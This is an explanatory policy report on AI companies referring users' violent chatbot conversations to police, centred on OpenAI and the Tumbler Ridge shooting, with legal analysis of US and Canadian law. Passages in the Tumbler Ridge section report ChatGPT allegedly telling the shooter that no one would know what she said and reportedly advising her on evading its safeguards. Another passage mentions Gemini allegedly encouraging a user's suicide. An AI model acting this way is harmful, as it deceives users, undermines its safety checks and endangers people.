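# Warnings of violence in chatbot logs, and when AI companies should tell the police

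## How a chatbot conversation can reach the police

Companies that run AI chatbots store what their users write, and some search the stored conversations for signs that a user intends to hurt someone. A company that finds such signs can close the account, alert a relative or go to the police. A referral is a report that the company makes to the police about a conversation no authority has asked for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) cites a company post of 30 October for that figure. The post gave no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome.

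Someone planning an attack may tell only a chatbot, so the company may hold the only record of the plan. That record sits among the conversations of hundreds of millions of people who will harm no one. Many of them also mention violence, because they write fiction, follow the news or are furious with an ex-husband. If the company keeps quiet, an attack may go ahead that a call to the police could have stopped, but if it reports freely, officers will turn up at the homes of people who have only typed messages.

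### From the chat window to the courtroom

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides the route to the police into five stages: the conversation, the automated flag, human review, the referral, and later use by police and courts. For example, in June 2026 police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a man accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

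At the first stage, the user types, the model answers and the company keeps a copy of the conversation, which no other person has read. Cheon and colleagues observe that people confide in chatbots much as they might in a therapist, but the company does not owe them a therapist's duty of confidentiality. The conversation is also a poor guide to intent, because someone planning violence may never mention it, while pages of rage may come from someone with no plan at all.

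The fullest public description of the next steps is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before giving an answer), blocklists of prohibited items, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. When these systems detect a possible problem, they flag the conversation or the account. No employee has read the conversation at this point, but the company has used it to look for danger, which is not why the user sent it. The software can miss a plan when each message looks harmless alone and only the pattern across many chats is alarming. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has worked on it. The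 software can also flag harmless writing, such as a crime novelist's draft.

Trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and they dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Most enforcement goes no further than a ban, which the user can appeal. Escalated cases get a longer investigation based on what OpenAI calls structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. Cheon and colleagues searched the company's public documents for these criteria and found no description of them.

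Reviewers see the messages but know little about the person who wrote them. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes the case of a man in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill a former girlfriend and that he had bought guns. OpenAI staff reviewed the messages and told the FBI, which passed them to local police. He later pleaded guilty and received probation, but his lawyer said that he had owned no guns, which nobody could have confirmed or ruled out from the log. Reviewers can also stop too soon. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence without telling the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

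A case that passes review has reached the referral threshold, the level of danger at which the company tells the police. OpenAI sets this threshold at an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, and says a case can meet it even if the user has not specified the target, means and timing. With a higher threshold, the police pursue fewer people for what they might do, but the company also fails to report more real plans. When the company refers a case, it sends the police account information and some or all of the conversation. A full history exposes private matters unrelated to the threat, but an excerpt may omit lines that would explain it.

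In the Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the state police made the arrest. Each handoff takes time, which matters if the danger is imminent, and can obscure where the suspicion began. For example, an early news report, Terra's *Brasileiro é preso após FBI identificar plano de matar o filho* (2026), credited the FBI with identifying the plan.

Once the police have a conversation, the company no longer controls how it is used. Investigators may use it to find and stop someone, and prosecutors may then use it to convict that person. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, reported messages in which she had allegedly threatened to attack a sheriff's office. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Words typed only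 to a machine may not amount to a criminal threat. Cheon and colleagues point out that some threat statutes presuppose that another person received the words or could have seen them.

The Brazilian suspect spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. In *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, Diniz (2026) consulted experts who had similar doubts about how much a log can prove without the full context of the exchange.

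### Referrals, requests and alerts

A chatbot conversation can reach the police in several ways. The police often begin with a suspect and then ask the company for data. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires US authorities to have a subpoena, court order or warrant for account information, and a warrant or its equivalent for the content of conversations. Occasionally investigators have a conversation but don't know the user's name. In September 2025, federal agents obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user from the wording of two harmless prompts, which the suspect had repeated to an undercover investigator (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026).

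Police can also make an emergency request, without a warrant, when someone's life or safety is in danger. Under OpenAI's policy, the officer must describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for ordinary legal process, specify the data needed and show how it would help avert the harm. The company then decides case by case. It disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025.

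In a referral, the company is the first to suspect the user. It searches conversations against its own criteria, then chooses whether to tell the police. OpenAI promises to notify users when a government demands their data, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it. But Cheon and colleagues examined the public documents of six large US companies and found none that promised to tell a user about a referral, even afterwards.

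The table sets OpenAI's figures for these routes side by side. The request and child-safety counts come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Route to the police | Who starts it | OpenAI's count |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | The company, by choice | Over 200 (July–September 2026) |
| Request for content | Police or another government agency | 146 (January–June 2026) |
| Emergency request | Police or another government agency | 28 (January–June 2026) |
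| Child abuse report | The company, under a legal duty | 126,597 (January–June 2026) |

OpenAI made about seven times as many referrals in three months as it received emergency requests in the six months before, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ in length. If its referrals keep to the published threshold, its own searches now lead to more disclosures about imminent danger than police inquiries do.

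Alerts to families need not involve the police. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. They cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that since July 2026 parents also get an alert when OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. For adults, OpenAI announced in April that it would add a trusted contact, someone the user picks in advance to be notified when the user may need support. Cheon and colleagues analyse only referrals to the police, because these can lead to a prosecution, whereas alerts to family or a trusted contact mainly lead to care. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that found failures in alerts about suicide risk.

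### The legal starting point in the United States

The main federal statute is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and remote data storage in mind. It generally forbids covered providers to disclose the contents of users' communications. The most relevant exception lets a provider give communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The communications must relate to the emergency. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so a company that reads an alarming conversation and does nothing has not broken this law.

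Two other exceptions could apply. A provider may disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property, but this has little to do with saving lives. It may also give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A company that runs classifiers over its users' conversations to find threats would have some trouble arguing that it obtained the contents inadvertently, so most referrals probably have to rely on the emergency exception.

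It is not certain that the Act applies to chatbots. It covers "electronic communication services" and "remote computing services", categories that easily fit email and cloud storage. In a 2026 conference panel discussion covered in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, lawyers agreed that many chatbots probably fit these categories too, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the definitions are outdated. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, also argues that the Act likely covers companies such as OpenAI, and infers that parties to civil lawsuits cannot subpoena them for the content of chats. If a court ruled that the Act does not cover chatbots, neither its limits on disclosure nor the exceptions to them would apply. Companies would then have more freedom to refer chats to the police, but the Act would still not require them to.

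The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but under the third-party doctrine a person generally loses its protection for information he voluntarily gives to someone else, such as a bank. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal court that had decided whether the doctrine applies to chatbot histories. The panel thought it should not, since these records can reveal more about a person than the phone location data that the Supreme Court protected in 2018. That dispute is about what the police may take without a warrant, and it does not settle when a company may volunteer a conversation.

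Congress requires online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whether or not any child is in immediate danger. The center reviews the reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in six months, or about 700 a day, although it notes that several may concern the same user or the same piece of content. Software can detect a known illegal image by matching its digital fingerprint, but it can't detect a user's intention to commit violence that way.

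### Two questions that sound alike

After an attack, investigators who read the attacker's chat history sometimes find a warning, meaning messages from before the attack that a trained reader could have taken as a sign of intended violence. With enough such cases, they could work out what share of attacks followed a warning, or P(warning | attack) in the notation of probability. A reviewer looking at a flagged conversation needs to know instead what share of the people who write messages like it go on to attack, which is P(attack | warning).

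The answers can be very different. Suppose ten people carried out attacks in one year and all ten had left warnings, while 10,000 others wrote equally alarming messages and did nothing. Then 100% of the attackers left warnings, but only about 0.1% of the people who wrote such messages carried out an attack. Someone who has read only the attackers' logs will find it hard to believe that the company failed to act, because they haven't seen the thousands of similar logs that made the attackers hard to pick out.

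The base rate is the share of all users who are planning violence in a given period. A false alarm is a flag or referral of someone who was not going to attack. A miss is a person planning an attack whom the system does not flag or refer. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged or referred people who were planning violence. It can be low even for an accurate system when the base rate is very low.

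OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals does not show how many of those people were planning violence, or how many planners the company missed. To support its statement that referrals help disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases, the Brazilian arrest and a cyberstalking case in Florida. Fuller statistics would help, but when police step in early enough to prevent an attack, outsiders may not be able to tell the plan they stopped from a false alarm.

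## What OpenAI saw before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, injured about 25 other people and killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI staff had read some of her conversations with ChatGPT and closed her account without telling the police. This is the clearest known case of a company reviewing a future attacker's messages and not reporting them, so people on every side of the debate about reporting cite it.

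OpenAI has admitted the outline of what happened. Journalists have reported more details, drawing on unnamed sources and chat logs they have seen. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia allege much more in lawsuits against the company, but no court has yet tested their claims.

### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February 2026. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account for a violation but did not refer her because, "based on what we could see at that time", they had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold.

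The Wall Street Journal had already reported more disagreement within the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of the Journal's story, the user had written about gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some of them saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. In a statement quoted in Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had considered alerting the authorities. Mother Jones (2026) wrote in an April investigation that the company had later confirmed the Journal's sequence of events. Staff almost certainly debated a referral, but it is less certain how many of them wanted one and how hard they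 pressed for it.

OpenAI has worded its threshold in more than one way. A spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", but O'Leary wrote of credible and imminent planning. A reviewer looking for planning needs something like a target, a weapon and a date, while one assessing risk can also consider whether the user has access to guns and enjoys imagining a massacre. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible when a user doesn't reveal a target, weapon or date, which suggests that reviewers in June 2025 were applying something close to the narrower planning test.

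The plaintiffs give a different account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers 30 complaints filed on 2 September by people who were present at the shooting. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, blocked the referral. An amended complaint of 8 December, described in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), also alleges that the company rejected the recommendation twice.

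| Claim about June 2025 | Standing | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| The company considered telling the police | Admitted | Says the activity did not meet its threshold |
| Some staff urged managers to contact the police | Reported by the Wall Street Journal | Confirmed the sequence of events, according to Mother Jones |
| Investigators recommended a referral and the company rejected it twice | Alleged | Says reviewers found no credible and imminent planning |
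| The global affairs team overruled the investigators | Alleged | Denies it |
| Concern for OpenAI's reputation and valuation influenced the decision | Alleged | Denies it, and says Sam Altman was not involved |

The claim about the global affairs team has the least support. One plaintiff made it "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not know first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had no part in the original decision. The claim that investigators recommended a referral is more plausible, because it fits the Journal's reporting that some staff wanted to call the police. But it may not be independent confirmation, because the plaintiffs' lawyers could have based it on that reporting.

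### What reviewers could have read

For most of 2026, nobody outside OpenAI and the police could judge the June decision, because the messages were secret. On 8 December, the plaintiffs filed complaints that quoted the logs without the earlier redactions. According to *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that in spring 2025 the user told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. The chatbot replied that violent thoughts without any intention of acting on them were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them, but had not done so.

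In other alleged exchanges, she told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms, discussed real places in the neighbouring province of Alberta as targets, and wrote that she was going to attack one of them. ChatGPT allegedly told her that it was taking her seriously and would not call the police. It also told her that she could say anything and no one would know, which was untrue.

Anyone trained in assessing threats would treat a statement of intent, a real location and access to guns as a warning. But the reviewers could act only on what existed in June 2025 and what the flag brought to their attention. The spring exchange took place before or around the time of the ban. Johnson gives no date for the shooter's statement that she would attack a particular place, so it is unclear whether anyone could have read it at the time of the decision. OpenAI's account of what it "could see at that time"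 and the plaintiffs' quotations may both be accurate.

According to one of the lawsuits filed in April, OpenAI's system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The phrase reads like the name of a category that the software assigns rather than a reviewer's finding, so it probably doesn't contradict the company's statement that it found no credible and imminent planning.

### The second account

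OpenAI admits that Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through another account after the ban. O'Leary wrote that the company already had a system for finding banned users who come back, but that it discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

The contents of the chats were not public until 24 September 2026, when Mother Jones published an investigation by its national affairs editor, Mark Follman. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the history from both accounts and had spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. He found long fantasies about mass killing, discussion of weapons, talk of becoming notorious, and uploaded images of deadly violence and self-harm. ChatGPT sometimes refused to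 take part and sometimes complied, and it reportedly gave the user advice on getting round its own safeguards. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) noted that the investigation does not disclose its sources, so readers had to take the quotations on trust until the December filings, which cover much of the same material.

Follman reported that Van Rootselaar, using a second account, told ChatGPT what had happened to the first. If that is right, the second account's log contained a message indicating that OpenAI had already banned the user, which might have helped the company find the account.

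Around August, roughly two months after the ban and six months before the attack, she allegedly asked ChatGPT whether people would idolise her as a mass shooter. Follman reported, and the plaintiffs also claim, that her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about school shootings. Flagging the August question would have given the company and the police about six months to act, while flagging the last exchanges would have left them very little time.

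In its motion to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI disputes the picture these extracts give and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It filed the motion some weeks before a version with most redactions removed became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help, and that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff.

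These totals are evidence against the charge that ChatGPT simply went along with her, but they do less to explain why nobody noticed her. Each refusal means the model treated a request as one it should not fulfil, and a monitoring system could count 1,800 refusals to one person, even if some had nothing to do with violence. The reported figures do not separate her two accounts, so they don't show how many refusals came after the ban.

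The lack of any mention of the school would have made it harder for police to know which building to protect. It also matters to the legal argument over whether OpenAI owed a duty to these particular victims. But it does not make the user look harmless if, as the plaintiffs allege, she was discussing attacks on other real places.

The plaintiffs claimed that updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to get from ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI replied that after a series of safety-focused answers, she complained about the newer version and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If she did switch, a second company may hold part of the record. It would also mean that OpenAI had much less to go on in the last months than the size of the whole log suggests.

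### What other people knew

Van Rootselaar also left signs of danger outside ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary, she allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. Mother Jones reported in April that she had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalisation, and that police went to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. It also reported that police at one point took guns from the house and later returned them. According to the authorities, she used different guns in the attack.

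On 14 October 2026, US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with her to plan the shooting, according to *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Grenada Chronicle. If prosecutors prove this allegation, at least one other person knew of the plan, and the ChatGPT logs were not the only evidence of it.

OpenAI's reviewers had the messages, but nothing made public indicates that they knew about the fire, the hospital stays or the confiscated guns. The police had a file on the household but did not know about the messages. A referral would have given the police the messages as well, though it is harder to say whether they could then have prevented the attack.

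### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

The RCMP confirmed to the Vancouver Sun that OpenAI told the police about the account after the attack. Mother Jones, citing the Canadian broadcaster CBC, reported that the first contact came two days after the shooting. What happened on the day in between is disputed. *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter’s ChatGPT history*, published by the Post Millennial, a partisan conservative outlet, drew on a statement by the province of British Columbia. It reported that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the attack and did not mention that it had known of worrying conversations.

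The public learned of this from the press about ten days after the shooting. By 21 February, when Bloomberg Law published *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged that it banned the account without referring it to the police. Five days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised protocol if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

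In a letter dated 23 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the account it banned in June. The letter ran in the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, and a spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was authentic. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Altman did not concede that the law had required OpenAI to alert the police, and the company argues in court that it had no duty to warn anybody.

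The company was much slower to let outsiders see the messages. When British Columbia announced its own lawsuit in September, Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI then asked the federal court in California to keep the logs sealed, citing the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request on 3 December, noting that the RCMP had not asked for sealing and that the province, as a plaintiff, opposed it. She allowed redactions only for specific guidance on making weapons and for references to third parties.

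Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding suggests that courts will not simply assume the Act applies, though Corley did not rule that it doesn't.

The complete logs are still not public because the two sides have not agreed on what the court should seal. Outsiders have extracts chosen by the plaintiffs, totals chosen by OpenAI, and a report by one journalist who saw large parts of the logs. The court will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

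### Detection, threshold and exclusion

People who say that OpenAI "missed" the shooter don't distinguish between three possible failures. Its systems may have failed to notice dangerous messages, its threshold for reporting may have kept it from telling the police about a dangerous case, or it may have failed to keep a banned user out. Each failure would need a different remedy.

In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's software flagged the account and staff read it. Detection may have been slow, since the plaintiffs say the violent messages began in the spring, but nobody has published how much time passed between the first of those messages and the flag.

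Much less is known about what happened with the second account. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged it, and the company declined to answer. OpenAI says it was not aware of the account until after the shooting. If that is literally true, no reviewer looked at the account before then, and detection failed on a log that Follman calls far more disturbing than anything previously known. But OpenAI may mean only that it had not connected the account to the shooter, in which case a reviewer might have seen a flag and treated it as a new user's first offence. A detection failure is more likely, but the published evidence does not establish it.

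The evidence about the threshold is stronger, and most of it comes from OpenAI. The company said in 2025 that the contents of the June account did not warrant a referral, and in 2026 that the same contents would, so the outcome depended on the criteria. O'Leary made the 2026 statement after eight people had died, when any company would have found it hard to say anything else. The staff debate is better evidence, because the employees who wanted to call the police said so before anyone knew what the user would do.

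The debate among OpenAI's staff does not prove that the threshold was unreasonable. OpenAI has not said how often its staff argue over a case like this, or how many other accounts from that summer would meet the newer criteria. The old threshold would look much harder to defend if there were five such accounts than if there were 5,000. If the plaintiffs are right that investigators found a credible threat and managers overruled them, who had the final say was a bigger problem than the criteria.

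OpenAI's failure to keep her out is the easiest to establish, because the company has admitted it. Its system for recognising returning users did not recognise her. The plaintiffs go further, claiming that the "ban" was only a one-off deactivation, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). A threat-assessment specialist told the magazine in its earlier investigation that people planning violence often work around bans and carry on, so OpenAI had reason to expect her to try to return.

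Keeping her off ChatGPT would not necessarily have made anyone safer, because she could have gone to a competitor, as she later said she would. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by cutting ties. The failure to keep her off probably mattered more because OpenAI lost a second chance to refer her to the police. If it had recognised her when she returned, its reviewers could have weighed the June messages, her return, and whatever she wrote next.

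OpenAI may have had another chance to alert the police without detecting anything new. O'Leary wrote in late February that the company had begun working with outside experts on its referral criteria "several months ago", which was before the attack. She did not mention whether anyone had rechecked the accounts that OpenAI closed under the old criteria. If the more flexible criteria were in force by early February and nobody had rechecked those accounts, OpenAI was holding a log that met its own criteria for referral to the police.

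## The case for a legal duty to report

In June 2025 OpenAI applied its own referral threshold to Van Rootselaar's account and decided what to do, and nobody outside the company knew it was making that decision. People who want a legal duty to report object to this arrangement as much as to the decision itself. They argue that even a careful company should not decide alone whether to tell the police about a possible killing.

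### What the duty is meant to correct

Once staff have read a flagged conversation, the company has the user's own words, which a teacher, a relative or a police officer may not have seen, and can easily pass them on. According to Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Nobody can be sure of that, but a call with a modest chance of preventing eight deaths would have been worth making. The difficulty is how many similar calls the company would have to make about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

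Supporters also argue that companies have an incentive to stay silent. A company that reports someone harmless may lose a customer and remind all the others that staff can read their chats, whereas if it stays silent and the user attacks, the victims are strangers. According to Jones and Jones, reporting for Reuters, the families' lawsuits accuse OpenAI's leaders of keeping quiet because a report would have exposed how much violent conversation takes place on ChatGPT, and so endangered a stock market listing at nearly $1 trillion. OpenAI denies that its valuation played any part. Even if that is true, the incentive exists, because a company can give too little weight to harm that falls on other people without having a bad motive. Lawsuits shift some of that harm back onto the company, but only if someone finds out what it knew.

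Legislators would also normally expect a say in the threshold for reporting, because setting it means deciding how many innocent people the police should visit for each attack they might stop. Owen and Hayes (2026), who work on technology policy at McGill University, made this argument to two Canadian ministers two weeks after the shooting, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. OpenAI had defended its caution by saying that over-enforcement could harm young people, for example if officers arrived unannounced at their door. Owen and Hayes thought this concern was "not entirely unreasonable" but that a company should not make the trade-off in private.

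But they do not want a duty to report as the main remedy. They warned the ministers that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that it would apply only when harm was already close. They proposed a regulator that could see how companies flag and escalate conversations, require the companies to assess and reduce risks, and oversee the conditions for a referral. They argued that under this system the government would have known OpenAI's threshold before the shooting instead of learning about it from the Wall Street Journal.

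British Columbia wants firmer rules. Attorney General Niki Sharma said that "we can no longer rely on companies to police themselves" (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for AI, asked the federal government for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" when a company identifies a credible risk. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) recounts that the federal culture minister, Marc Miller, also cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended his online safety bill before a parliamentary committee. But his bill contains no duty to call the police. All these people want to stop companies from deciding alone whether to report a user, but fewer of them want the law to require a report.

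### The therapist's duty to protect

American law does not usually hold anyone liable for failing to stop someone else's crime. An important exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A psychiatric outpatient told his clinicians at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. They concluded that he should be confined, and they notified the campus police. The officers found him rational, made him promise to stay away from her, and released him. He later killed her, and her parents sued.

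Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, sets out the duty that the Tarasoff case placed on therapists. When therapists determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, they must use reasonable care to protect the people they could reasonably identify as the victims. California codified the principle in 1985, and since 2013 the statute has required therapists to "protect" rather than to "warn and protect". They can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

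The statute is narrower than the court's rule. It applies only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence, so a therapist is not liable for failing to infer a danger that the patient never voiced. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to disclose a threat but don't require it, and four that recognise no such duty in any form.

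In *Tarasoff*, the clinicians told the police, but nobody told the woman in danger. People who cite the case against OpenAI tend to overlook this. A duty that a company could satisfy by telling the police would have made no difference in that case.

### Lior's narrow version for AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes extending part of this duty to companies that run chatbots. In a later article for Fortune, Lior (2026) described a duty "triggered only when an AI system flags a user's behavior" and people have reviewed it. The duty could apply first to the most serious and credible threats. Depending on the case, a company might have to restrict the account, alert the authorities or notify an emergency contact the user had named.

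She has a practical reason for using negligence law. People who sue over a chatbot's answers often argue that it is a defective product, and courts then have to decide whether software that writes text is a product and what would count as a defect in it. A duty to protect avoids much of this, because the court can ask what the company's staff knew and whether they acted reasonably. Courts have long experience with those questions.

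The analogy is weakest on the relationship. The California court relied on the bond between therapist and patient, and someone who opens a ChatGPT account has no such bond with OpenAI. But OpenAI's founder has compared chats with conversations that a therapist must keep confidential, according to *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), a UW Tech Policy Lab post about a New York Times article. Ryan Calo, a law professor and co-director of the lab, responded that a therapist's confidentiality does not necessarily hold when harm is pending. A company that asks for the same confidentiality as a therapist will find it awkward to reject the exception for pending harm.

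Lior thinks the looser relationship between AI companies and their users actually helps her case. *Tarasoff* forced therapists to break a confidence that their profession requires them to keep. AI companies owe their users much less confidentiality, so disclosure is a less serious breach. This is a good argument about what the law now allows, but it would lose its force if legislators gave chatbot conversations stronger protection, as some people think they should.

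Lior concedes that even psychotherapists struggle to show that they can predict violence, so this difficulty is not unique to chatbot reviewers. But a court can ask what a competent therapist would have done, because therapists are trained in a profession with its own standards. Chatbot reviewers have no such standards yet, so a jury might rely on the company's internal rules instead. That would punish a company that wrote strict rules and broke them more than one that wrote hardly any.

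The greatest practical difference between therapists and AI companies is scale. A therapist meets a limited number of patients and can follow up on a worrying answer, while a company has hundreds of millions of users and its reviewers usually have only text. Lior accepts that there would probably be a substantial number of false alarms, because violent talk is so common online. Many users who talk about violence also name no target, whereas the clinicians in *Tarasoff* could work out who was in danger. Since then, some courts have required only that harm be foreseeable, while others have required a closer link to a particular victim.

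The narrow trigger would cover OpenAI's decision in June 2025, because software had flagged the account and staff had read it. It would not cover the second account if no one reviewed it. It also may not cover *Gavalas v. Google*, which Lior uses to show why a duty is urgent. In that case, a father alleges that the chatbot Gemini encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but Lior does not mention any human review. If no one at Google read those flags, the company would have had no duty to report, because the duty begins with human review.

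Knowing about a conversation is also different from knowing that it is dangerous enough to report, and Lior's trigger defines only the first. She suggests starting with the most serious and credible threats. That standard is close to the "imminent and credible" risk that OpenAI already uses, so the company could argue that it had met the duty in June 2025. But the duty would allow a judge or jury to examine the decision afterwards, with access to the messages and the staff debate.

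### What the law requires, and what legislators propose

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would regulate large chatbots along with social media and create a Digital Safety Commission. Several parts of *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) deal with planned violence, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP. They would apply when content gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a low bar, because reasonable suspicion in Canadian criminal law requires a possibility based on objective facts, not a probability, and the bill requires suspicion only of a *risk*. The bill does not mention imminence. The June 2025 account would probably have met this test. However,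 the Commission could set a higher one in the guidelines, and it must consider privacy and freedom of expression when it writes them.

A company could ignore the guidelines without breaking the law, because the bill's penalties apply only to breaches of the Act, its regulations and the Commission's orders. The guidelines could still matter in court, where a family suing for negligence could use them as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

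Section 58 is more demanding and would require every regulated chatbot company to give the Commission its criteria for telling the police, "if any", along with the number of notifications, the agencies it told and the circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances and anything else that could prejudice an investigation. This is close to what Owen and Hayes asked for. A company that withheld the information would face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

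The same penalty would apply to breaches of section 51, which covers the chatbot's conduct during a conversation. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service must end the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Nobody has to tell the police, but section 52 lets the government make regulations on how companies must "address situations" of this kind. The government could arguably use that power to make referrals compulsory later, without a new Act.

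Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. This is hard to reconcile fully with section 51, because a chatbot can't interrupt a user who threatens murder unless software checks what the user types. The two provisions can coexist if the model checks messages as it replies and no employee sees the result. But in practice, every regulated chatbot would still need a way to detect violent intent.

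The bill was still in committee on 5 December 2026. MediaPolicy.ca expected one more day of testimony before members turned to amendments in the new year, and noted that the government's majority lets Miller decide which ones pass. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticised the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. British Columbia welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

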